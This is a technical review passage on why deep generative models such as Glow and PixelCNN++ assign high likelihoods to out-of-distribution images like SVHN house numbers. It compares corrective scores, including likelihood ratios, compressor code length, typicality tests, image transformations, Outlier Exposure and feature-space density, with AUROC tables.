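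In information theory, a distribution's typical set contains the inputs, or sequences of inputs, whose average log-density is close to the distribution's overall average. Nearly all samples fall in this set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) conjectures that SVHN images lie in a dense region outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10, and proposes flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. It also reports that detection results on this pair of data sets varied drastically between kinds of generative model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) obtained good results with a different typicality test, and concludes that the failure of a likelihood threshold does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

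Checking typicality also misses some outliers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any score computed from an input, there is some outlier distribution on which it does no better than guessing. In the Gaussian example, outliers could lie at the usual distances from the centre but all in the same direction. Their log-densities would be distributed exactly like those of ordinary samples, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality check could distinguish them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary, since many other sets contain nearly all of the probability too.

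### Entropy and intrinsic dimension

The identity that ties training to the Kullback–Leibler divergence also holds for outliers. Rearranged, it gives their average log-likelihood under a model $p_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) - H(q).$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits the outliers, which is what a detector needs. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the outliers are, regardless of the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that low entropy can hide a large divergence. In the example with two Gaussians, the divergence lowers the outliers' average log-likelihood by 1,410 bits. But halving the standard deviation lowers their entropy by one bit per coordinate, or 3,072 bits in total, which leaves the advantage of 1,662 bits.

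The entropies of real images are unknown, but published likelihoods set upper limits on them. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for the SVHN test images, so their entropy can't be higher than that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 bits per dimension for the same images. The divergence must account for at least the difference of 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. Being unfamiliar therefore does lower the likelihood of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, but their likelihood is still high for other reasons.

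Poor fit, as well as entropy, may contribute to the 1.075-bit gap. An autoregressive model with self-attention has reached 2.85 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so at least 0.61 of Glow's 3.464 bits on that data set come from poor fit. It is unclear how much of the gap each explains.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tried to raise the entropy of SVHN images directly by adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. They scored the images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This fits the entropy account but doesn't isolate entropy, because noisy house numbers are also less like anything in the training data. They also replaced each image with pure noise, using stronger noise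 for images that resembled the training data less, and detection by likelihood worked about as well as when they added the noise to the image. This result is harder to explain without entropy, because the amount of noise alone was enough to put the likelihoods in the right order.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) bases its explanation on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which images can vary around a given point. Simple images have few such directions. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region that is very thin in many directions can be very dense and still hold almost no probability. Suppose a region of simple images is only 0.01 thick in ten directions where the training data have a spread of about 1. Its volume is then smaller by a factor of $10^{20}$. If the model assigns it a probability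 of only $10^{-12}$, its density is still $10^8$ times as high as among the training data. This would explain why models give high likelihoods to simple images but never generate them.

As support, the paper reports that a detector using both likelihood and an estimate of intrinsic dimension does much better than one using likelihood alone. This evidence is indirect, because almost any correction for simple images would probably help, whichever of these explanations is right.

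### What neighbouring pixels predict

None of this says what the networks learn that makes simple images so likely. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the layers of RealNVP, an earlier flow similar to Glow. Each layer leaves one part of the image unchanged and uses it to compute a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for each value in the other part:

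$$x_{\text{change}} \leftarrow (x_{\text{change}} + t)\, e^{s}.$$

The volume term is the sum of the log-scales $s$, so training favours large values of $s$. But a large $s$ also pushes the output far from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the Gaussian term of the likelihood, unless $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is already close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when $-t$ accurately predicts the missing pixels $x_{\text{change}}$.

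In a common design, the two parts of the image alternate like the squares of a chessboard. The easiest way to predict a missing pixel is then to copy its neighbours, which works on almost any image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, especially in plain backgrounds.

They then forced the layers to predict one half of the image from the other half, so that a pixel's neighbours were mostly unavailable. The first layer predicted badly, but later layers predicted digits almost perfectly because the first layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other, and later layers recovered it. Passing the layers' computations through a bottleneck of 10 or 50 numbers hindered both shortcuts, and Fashion-MNIST then received a higher likelihood than MNIST. With CelebA as the training data,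 SVHN scored slightly higher even with the bottleneck.

Autoregressive models do not have these layers, but they also predict pixels from nearby ones. The earlier experiment suggested this, since PixelCNN++ kept nearly all of its likelihood with a small window. Schirrmeister and colleagues used Spearman correlation to measure how much of a flow's ranking comes from such local detail. This correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

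The simplest score that Schirrmeister and colleagues tested takes the difference between each pixel and the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, and adds up how common those differences are. It ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 images much as Glow did, with a correlation above 0.83. Small flows trained only on 8-by-8 patches reached a correlation above 0.95. In another experiment, they split images into waves of different frequencies and combined the wave strengths of one image with the wave positions of another. The mixture looks like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the image it resembled.

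Glow models ranked images almost identically whether they were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or a large collection of miscellaneous web images. The correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of models.

The design of the network mattered more. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. On Fashion-MNIST, this made the likelihood much worse, from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but improved detection of MNIST images, raising AUROC from 15% to 81%.

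### Would a perfect model do better?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the paradox to errors in the models. If house numbers lay in a dense but rarely sampled part of the true CIFAR-10 distribution, someone who collected enough CIFAR-10 images would eventually find one. They consider this implausible even with infinitely many samples. If they are right, the true probability of a house number is zero, so a perfect model would give it zero likelihood and a density threshold would detect every one.

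They add that no detector could be perfect if the two distributions did overlap. This is true but barely supports their case, because the unavoidable error can be negligible. The two Gaussians above overlap everywhere, yet their samples are almost never confused.

Their stronger point is that a tiny error is enough to give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 Glow model needs about 1,020 more bits for an SVHN image than the SVHN Glow model does, which is roughly what we would expect if it assigned only $2^{-1020}$ of its probability to house numbers. It would never generate a house number, but each one would still get a higher likelihood than an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, because that tiny probability is spread over a very small set.

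Training does little to remove such an error. Even if a model reserved a thousandth of its probability for house numbers, this would lower the log-likelihood of each CIFAR-10 image by only 0.0014 bits, out of more than 10,000. Kirichenko and colleagues prove a general version: for any finite set of outliers, one can redistribute a model's probability so that the training images keep their likelihoods and the outliers get arbitrarily high ones. The two models score the same on the training objective, so the choice between them depends on the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some solutions rather than others. Flows can separate the data sets, since Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to do so by explicitly lowering the likelihood of the outliers.

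Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, take the opposite view of what a perfect model would achieve. They start from a point Smola and colleagues had already raised, that density depends on the choice of coordinates. Whether an object is an outlier should not depend on how a file format stores it, so they propose that an invertible change of coordinates should never alter whether a detector flags an object, a principle that density thresholds violate.

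A one-dimensional example shows how a change of coordinates can make density useless for detecting outliers. Suppose normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian and outliers follow a Gaussian centred at 1 with the same spread, as in the two-dimensional test data of *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022). A threshold on the true density has an AUROC of about 64%. Replacing each input with its percentile among normal inputs loses no information, but it spreads the normal inputs evenly between 0 and 1. Every input then has the same density, so the AUROC drops to 50%.

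Le Lan and Dinh extend this to many dimensions by replacing each element with its percentile given the earlier elements, using the conditional distributions that an autoregressive model learns. A typicality test also fails in the new coordinates because every input looks equally typical. Other changes of coordinates can produce any ranking of densities.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is above zero everywhere, whereas Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume that it is zero for the outliers that matter, and a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates. The argument from coordinates also can't directly explain the PixelCNN results, because PixelCNN works with discrete pixel values, whose probabilities don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The argument shows that using density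 to measure strangeness needs further justification, but it doesn't explain why images of house numbers score so high.

### Models trained on a single image

If the paradox came mainly from the training data, changing the data should change it. Lu, Hao and Chen tested this by ranking the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of network. Two were autoregressive: PixelCNN++ and iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel. The others were Glow and a diffusion model, along with I-JEPA and DINOv2, which compute features rather than generate images. For I-JEPA and DINOv2, they estimated density from how much the network stretches the space around each image. This estimate may not be a true probability density, but it can still rank the images.

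Every model except DINOv2 ranked smooth, plain images highest and busy, textured ones lowest. The rankings from PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model had a correlation of 0.89, and each correlated at 0.75 with iGPT's. I-JEPA's ranking correlated less strongly, at 0.46 with the diffusion model's and 0.49 with iGPT's. Ranking images by JPEG file size, smallest first, gave a correlation of 0.90 with PixelCNN++, 0.76 with the diffusion model, 0.73 with iGPT and 0.58 with I-JEPA.

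Next, Lu, Hao and Chen retrained three of the models on only the 10% of training images that the original models had given the lowest density, which are also the most complex. They then trained each on a single image, the one that all three original models had given the lowest density. The table shows how well each new ranking of the test images agrees with the ranking of the fully trained model. Where two numbers appear, they come from two different points in training.

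| Training images | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Most complex 10% | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One complex image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.84 |

After training on a single complicated image, iGPT and Glow still gave the highest density to simple images that were not in the training data. They could not have learned from that data that simple images are common. iGPT did not rank images this way before training, so its ranking comes from how the network learns. Glow already had part of this ranking before training, evidently because of its architecture.

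PixelCNN++ is an exception. When trained on one image, it ranked other images by how much they shared that image's colours and textures. Lu, Hao and Chen suspect that its convolutions make it especially prone to overfitting local appearance. But when trained on 10% of the data, it recovered almost the full ranking, so the exception may reflect the single-image training more than PixelCNN++'s normal behaviour.

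DINOv2 is the other exception. Its ranking on CIFAR-10 was practically unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. Lu, Hao and Chen attribute this to enlarging CIFAR-10's small images, since DINOv2 takes much larger ones as input. The rankings of DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.57) on full-sized ImageNet pictures of eagles, which supports this guess. However, I-JEPA and the diffusion model were also given enlarged images and were much less affected.

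Their broad claim that deep networks favour simple data therefore has exceptions, but it holds for the main likelihood models under ordinary training. They do not claim to know why networks favour simple data.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 pictures, probably have lower entropy and fewer intrinsic dimensions, and have neighbouring pixels that are easier to predict from one another. These are largely different measures of simplicity, and adding noise or selecting smoother images changes several of them together. The work on local pixels also suggests how a network could learn to assign higher likelihoods to simpler images in data it was not trained on. The claim about each colour's overall variance is the only specific one that has clearly failed a test.

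The disagreement is over whether images of house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 or only under models of it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath say only under models, and they reject the typical-set explanation for that reason. But they point out that the original paper on typicality was about the model's typical set, not the data's. In that form, the two explanations are compatible, because a model can wrongly give these images a high density and still give them so little total probability that they never appear among its samples.

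The single-image experiments suggest that model error is the immediate cause. A distribution that consists of one picture gives every other picture a probability of zero, so the high densities that iGPT and Glow assigned to simple images must be mistakes. But this doesn't show that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would score its images above unfamiliar ones, because nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, but maintain that entropy could cause it even without any model error.

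The answer affects what researchers should try. If model error is the whole cause, raw likelihood should eventually work as models improve. So far there is little sign of that. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR-10 considerably better than Glow but is almost as bad at detecting house numbers. If even a perfect density can fail, a detector needs to compare the likelihood with something else, such as a second model or a measure of the image's complexity.

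## Can the likelihood be corrected into a useful score?

The best possible test divides the density of the training data by the density of the outliers. Nobody knows the second density, so a correction has to substitute something for it. Researchers have tried a second model, a file compressor, the likelihood's own average, scrambled copies of the image and real outliers from the web. Each substitute involves an assumption about what the outliers will be like.

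### Dividing by a background model

Ren and colleagues assume that an input has two parts. The background part, $x_B$, follows general statistics that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share, such as the black area around a handwritten digit. The semantic part, $x_S$, contains the patterns specific to the training data. If the parts are independent, then

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S),$$

and the background can dominate the product. When they trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Digits are mostly black, so they scored high.

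It is rarely possible to say which pixels belong to which part. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second density model, $p_{\theta_0}$, which should capture only the background, and subtract its log-likelihood from that of the ordinary model $p_\theta$:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x).$$

A low ratio suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. If both models predict the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the semantic terms remain.

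The background model has the same architecture but trains on corrupted data. Each pixel or letter has a probability $\mu$, the mutation rate, of being replaced with a random one. This destroys specific patterns but leaves overall frequencies roughly intact. Rates of 0.1 to 0.2 worked well in most of the researchers' experiments. They also tried a penalty on large network weights, which discourages the background model from memorising detail.

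At a rate of zero, both models learn the same distribution, so the ratio is the same for every input. At a rate of one, the background model trains on pure noise and gives every input the same probability, so the ratio ranks inputs exactly as the raw likelihood does. The useful range lies between these extremes, but it can't be derived from theory.

In the earlier example, the ordinary model gave the letters of the DNA sequence GATC the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose the background model has learned only that G and C are common, so at every position it gives G and C 0.4 each and A and T 0.1 each. The ordinary model gives the letters of an unfamiliar sequence, GCGC, the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

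| Sequence | Ordinary model | Background model | Ratio | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATC (familiar) | 0.0100 | 0.0016 | 6.25 | 2.64 |
| GCGC (unfamiliar) | 0.0320 | 0.0256 | 1.25 | 0.32 |

The unfamiliar sequence, GCGC, has 3.2 times the likelihood of the familiar one, GATC. The likelihood ratio between the ordinary and background models reverses this order, because the background model predicts GCGC almost as well as the ordinary model does. GATC gains most from its T, which has a probability of 0.8 under the ordinary model, given the letters before it, but only 0.1 under the background model.

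Real bacterial DNA has the same problem. Ren and colleagues built a benchmark from bacterial genomes cut into pieces of 250 letters. The ten ID classes are genera discovered before 2011, and the 60 outlier classes in the test were discovered after the start of 2016. This is closer to real use than pairing two image collections, since a diagnostic classifier will be given bacteria that nobody had described when it was trained. GC content, the share of letters that are G or C, varies from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. It strongly affected the likelihood under their LSTM, so a sequence could score high just because it was rich in G and C. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC content.

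These are their AUROC figures, in per cent, with three classifier-based detectors for comparison:

| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Known against new bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.9 | 9.5 | 62.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 99.4 | 93.1 | 75.5 |
| MSP | 73.4 | 91.0 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 94.2 | 72.8 | 52.5 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 85.7 | 94.6 | 69.5 |

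The ratio beat every other method tested on clothing and on DNA. On CIFAR-10 the 20 classifiers scored slightly higher, but the ratio varied so much between runs that the difference means little, and the classifiers had class labels to learn from. The ratio's 75.5% score on DNA means that a sequence from a new genus still looks more normal than one from a known genus about a quarter of the time.

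The mutated data alone do not explain the gain. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell ordinary inputs from mutated ones and used its output as a score. That score reached only 45.5%, 50.8% and 63.5% on the three tasks.

Ren and colleagues trained their models without outliers but used some to choose the mutation rate and the weight penalty. For the clothing model, they used images of typeface letters from a set called notMNIST. For the CIFAR-10 model, they used greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, and for the DNA model, they used genera discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also tuned the clothing model without any real outliers, using training images with 2% of their pixels mutated. AUROC against MNIST was still 95.8%, and they conclude that the settings are easy to tune.

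The paper's own figures cast doubt on using mutated images instead of real outliers for tuning. In the tabulated run, AUROC against the letters in notMNIST ranged from 35.8% to 79.8% depending on the settings. The settings chosen using mutated images gave 41.4%, which is worse than guessing, so the resulting detector would have missed letters even though it detected digits.

In *Shaken, and Stirred*, a later rerun by Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) also did worse, with 75% for clothing against digits and 90% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They attribute the drop to their simpler network, but their mutation rates could also explain it. They used 0.1 for greyscale images and 0.3 for colour images, whereas the best rates in the original experiments were 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

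### Subtracting a compressor's code length

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the background model with an ordinary file compressor. Their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the image after lossless compression and both terms are in bits per dimension. High scores indicate outliers.

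Their reason was that, for models trained on CIFAR-10, log-likelihood and compressed size had a correlation below −0.9 across their collection of data sets. Compressed size alone would therefore have detected outliers about as accurately as the likelihood.

This score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that spends $L$ bits on an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so it serves as a background model for images of every kind. The PixelCNN++ that Ren and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needed an average of 3.20 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images and 2.15 for house numbers. If a compressor needed 4.5 and 2.8, subtracting these would give scores of −1.30 and −0.65, and the house numbers would now be the more suspicious group.

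Serrà and colleagues report these AUROC figures, in per cent, for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and a compressor called FLIF:

| Outliers | Likelihood | After subtracting code length |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| CelebA | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| Random noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The corrected likelihood detects simple outliers very well and still detects noise. The correction barely affects the detection of CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complicated as CIFAR-10's, and it makes Tiny ImageNet harder to detect.

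The results with Glow look better, including 73.6% for CIFAR-100. However, Serrà and colleagues compared the outliers with the model's training images, not with held-out ones. With Glow, CIFAR-10's own test images reached 61.8% in this comparison, when a detector of new classes should give 50%. Some of Glow's apparent success with CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes from the difference between images it had trained on and images it hadn't. PixelCNN++ had much less of this problem, with 51.4%.

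A compressor is also an imperfect universal model. Umapathi and colleagues used PixelCNN++ to score images of a single colour. These images all compress to practically the same size, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. For images made of repeating colour sequences, the compressed size varied by a factor of about 100 while the likelihood barely changed. Taking the best of three compressors didn't remove either problem.

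The score uses no outliers and has nothing to tune apart from the choice of compressor. It assumes that a trained model loses its advantage over a general compressor on unfamiliar images. That seems to hold for house numbers but not for photographs of new kinds of animal, which a model trained on CIFAR-10 can compress about as well as CIFAR-10 images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models. In these models, image complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms of the likelihood bound, and a ratio that corrects for this performed comparably to other leading generative detectors.

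### Typicality tests and ensembles

To flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, the test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* takes a batch of $M$ inputs and measures how far their average negative log-likelihood lies from the model's entropy $H$, which is the value to expect for the model's own samples:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|.$$

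The entropy of a neural network has no simple formula, so it has to be estimated. Averaging the negative log-likelihood over the training images gave markedly better detection than averaging it over samples from the model, which would be the obvious estimate. This is a slight problem for the theory, which concerns the model's typical set, because it suggests that the model's samples and the real data have different typical likelihoods. To set the threshold, a program draws many random batches of $M$ images from held-out ID data, computes $\hat{\epsilon}$ for each and takes, for example, the 99th percentile.

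The test is far more sensitive when it averages over a batch of images. Suppose ID images average 3.2 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, and outliers average 2.9. For one image, the difference is half a standard deviation, which is nearly useless. The average of 25 ID images has a standard deviation of only 0.12, so the same difference is 2.5 standard deviations. But the whole batch has to come from one source, because averaging hides a single outlier among 24 normal images.

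The typicality test assumes that the average likelihood of outliers differs from that of the training data. It needs no examples of outliers and doesn't assume that they are simple. The paper shows that the test can miss outliers when their typical set lies inside the model's. This is more likely for a model with high entropy, because its typical set is larger. The test can miss subtle outliers for this reason even in large batches.

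*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) objects that all these methods reduce the model to one or a few numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution over all variables from sums and products of distributions over smaller groups of them. The test records the likelihoods at many points inside the circuit, averages them over a batch and compares the averages with those the circuit predicts for ID data. These predictions can be calculated exactly, so the test doesn't need held-out data to set the threshold. On tabular data and MNIST, it did better than tests that used only the final likelihood. The method so far covers only discrete variables, and it still needs a batch.

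Ensembles offer a different source of evidence. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) proposes training several generative models independently and scoring an input by

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where the mean and variance run over the models and a low score indicates an outlier. WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistic for comparing models. The idea is that the models agree about inputs like their training data but disagree about others, so an outlier with a high average likelihood should lose it through the variance term.

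Ren and colleagues tested an ensemble of five models and found little benefit. Its AUROC was 22.1% for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 14.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. For bacterial DNA it was 62.8%, close to the result for the raw likelihood. An ensemble assumes that its models make different mistakes on outliers, but likelihood models seem to make the same ones. Even flows that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on different data sets ranked images almost identically. If all five models favour smooth images, they will all assign high likelihoods to the smooth house numbers in SVHN.

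### Comparing an image with scrambled copies

Umapathi and colleagues compare each image with rearranged copies of itself, so they need neither a second model nor a compressor. They first removed the innermost layers of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. These layers work at the coarsest resolution and relate distant parts of the image. Removing them noticeably changed the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images but hardly affected that of house numbers. In a model of celebrity portraits, turning faces upside down lowered their likelihood, but turning traffic signs upside down made almost no difference.

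This suggests that a model learns the large-scale layout of its training images but predicts unfamiliar images from neighbouring pixels alone. A transformation $T$ that disturbs the layout and leaves most neighbouring pixels together should therefore cost familiar images more. The score adds up the losses over several transformations:

$$S(x) = \sum_k \big[\log p(x) - \log p(T_k(x))\big].$$

Here a low score indicates an outlier. "Stirring" uses seven transformations: three rotations, a mirror image and three rotations of the mirror image. "Shaking" cuts the image into halves or quarters and rearranges them in the nine ways that leave no piece in its original place.

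This score fails on random noise, because a noise image and its copies all have extremely low likelihoods that differ erratically. So the detector first flags any image whose log-likelihood is more than three median absolute deviations (a measure of spread) below the training median. Without that step, the AUROC of stirring fell as low as 55% on greyscale noise.

With it, stirring reached 98% for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 94% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Averaged over all the colour data sets, stirring did about 5% better than the compression score with the best of three compressors, and shaking did about 2% worse. Stirring failed most clearly when a model of handwritten letters was tested on digits, where it reached about 82%. This is unsurprising, since O looks much like 0, and Z like 2. There was no gain on photographs of retinas, which are round and have several axes of symmetry.

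Stirring and shaking use no knowledge of particular outliers, but they assume that the training images have a consistent layout and that outliers do not share it. The colour experiments didn't include CIFAR-100, which would have tested the second assumption. An image of an unfamiliar animal standing upright might well lose as much likelihood when turned upside down as an image of a familiar one. An upside-down photograph of a familiar dog would probably look like an outlier, which is a mistake if the purpose is to find new classes.

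### Training the density model on real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues brought in outliers openly. They trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and then continued for two more passes through the data with Outlier Exposure. Each step pairs an ID image $x_{\text{in}}$ with an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$ and applies the margin loss

$$\max\{0,\; N + \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\},$$

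where $\mathrm{nll}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the whole image and $N$ is the number of pixels. The loss is zero only once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the ID image's by at least one unit per pixel. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is a margin of 1,024.

Mean AUROC over eight sets of outliers rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. It rose from 15.8% to 75.8% for SVHN, but only from 52.4% to 68.5% for CIFAR-100. To catch 95% of SVHN images, the improved detector still had to wrongly flag 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 98.8%. In the same paper, an ordinary classifier trained without outliers and scored by MSP reached 91.8% AUROC on SVHN.

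The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same web collection used for classifiers, without the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They are much closer to CIFAR-100's photographs than to house numbers, which may explain why Outlier Exposure improved detection of CIFAR-100 by 16 percentage points, while subtracting the code length improved it by less than one. The result for CIFAR-100 therefore depends on having outliers of roughly the right kind.

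Exposure didn't train the model to reject everything unfamiliar. One of the eight test sets consisted of random images in which each value takes one of two extremes, unlike anything in a web collection. AUROC on that set rose only from 44.2% to 56.5%.

### Adding noise in proportion to unfamiliarity

Kim and Yoon leave the flow unchanged and alter its input. Adding noise to house numbers had lowered their likelihood, but a detector can't know in advance which inputs are outliers. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), guesses from a separate network. It computes features of the input with a ResNet-152, an image classifier that others had trained on ImageNet, and compares them with the stored features of every training image. The cosine similarity to the closest match is $\lambda$, which is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. The flow then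 scores

$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, ((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value used in the main experiments, an input with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. More noise means a lower likelihood, so the likelihood drops more for less familiar inputs.

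Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with earlier corrections on ten pairs of data sets, using the same flow architecture, ResFlow. The table gives AUROC in per cent for five of these pairs, with the ID set named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6 | 63.5 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 97.9 |
| Code length subtracted | 79.4 | 62.5 | 88.1 | 57.4 | 34.1 |
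| Typicality, single images | 88.7 | 36.3 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 96.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 70.2 | 97.2 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| SPEM | 99.2 | 98.3 | 92.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone | 99.5 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The earlier corrections all repair the famous failure on SVHN, but each of them damages at least one other pair. The worst case is a model of digits tested on clothing. The raw likelihood works there because clothing is the more complicated of the two, and both the code length and the background ratio then correct in the wrong direction. Someone who knew that outliers would be simpler than the training data could choose a correction accordingly, but that is knowledge about the outliers. (These figures are not directly comparable with those for PixelCNN++. The greyscale images here had three identical colour channels, and even the raw likelihood gave 88% on Fashion-MNIST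 against MNIST.)

SPEM has no such bad case, but this is due to its similarity score. That score alone, without any flow, matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs (last row of the table). Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and don't claim that SPEM surpasses the similarity score. They present SPEM mainly as evidence about entropy.

They argue that the flow improves the score when the similarity is less reliable. To test this, they drew artificial similarity values that gave an AUROC of only about 76%, used them to set the noise, and scored SVHN against three other data sets. With the smaller setting $\alpha = 0.1$, SPEM reached 78% to 82%, which is better than the artificial similarity alone. But ResFlow's raw likelihood had already scored above 99% on the same three pairs, so the badly chosen noise made detection much worse than using the flow alone.

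SPEM trains on no outliers, but its features come from a classifier already trained on 1,000 categories of ImageNet photographs. Those features carry a lot of information about how kinds of objects differ, and none of the other corrections in the table use it.

### Measuring density in feature space

If features account for most of a score's success, one could estimate density in feature space from the start. Järve and colleagues suspected that likelihood fails because of pixels rather than density itself. They trained a diffusion model on feature vectors taken from just before the final layer of ResNet-18 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark.

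A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into Gaussian noise. Ordinarily it gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. Järve and colleagues used a deterministic version of the process, in which a feature vector $z$ moves according to a differential equation $dz/dt = f(z,t)$. Its log-density is then

$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_T(z(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot f(z(t),t)\,dt.$$

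As in a normalising flow, the first term is the Gaussian density at the end point and the integral is the volume term. They tested both the full density and the first term alone, which they call the prior likelihood.

These are their AUROC figures in per cent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The Gaussian and nearest-neighbour scores use the same features.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near outliers | CIFAR-10, far outliers | CIFAR-100, near outliers | ImageNet-200, near outliers |
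|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 87.3 | 91.7 | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| Prior likelihood | 89.4 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 59.1 |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 |

The diffusion density does not show the likelihood paradox on CIFAR-10. Without a background model or compressor, it detects house numbers with an AUROC of 93.3% and CIFAR-100 images with 86.5%, compared with about 10% and 52% for pixel models. This is good evidence that the choice of representation matters more than any correction to pixel likelihoods.

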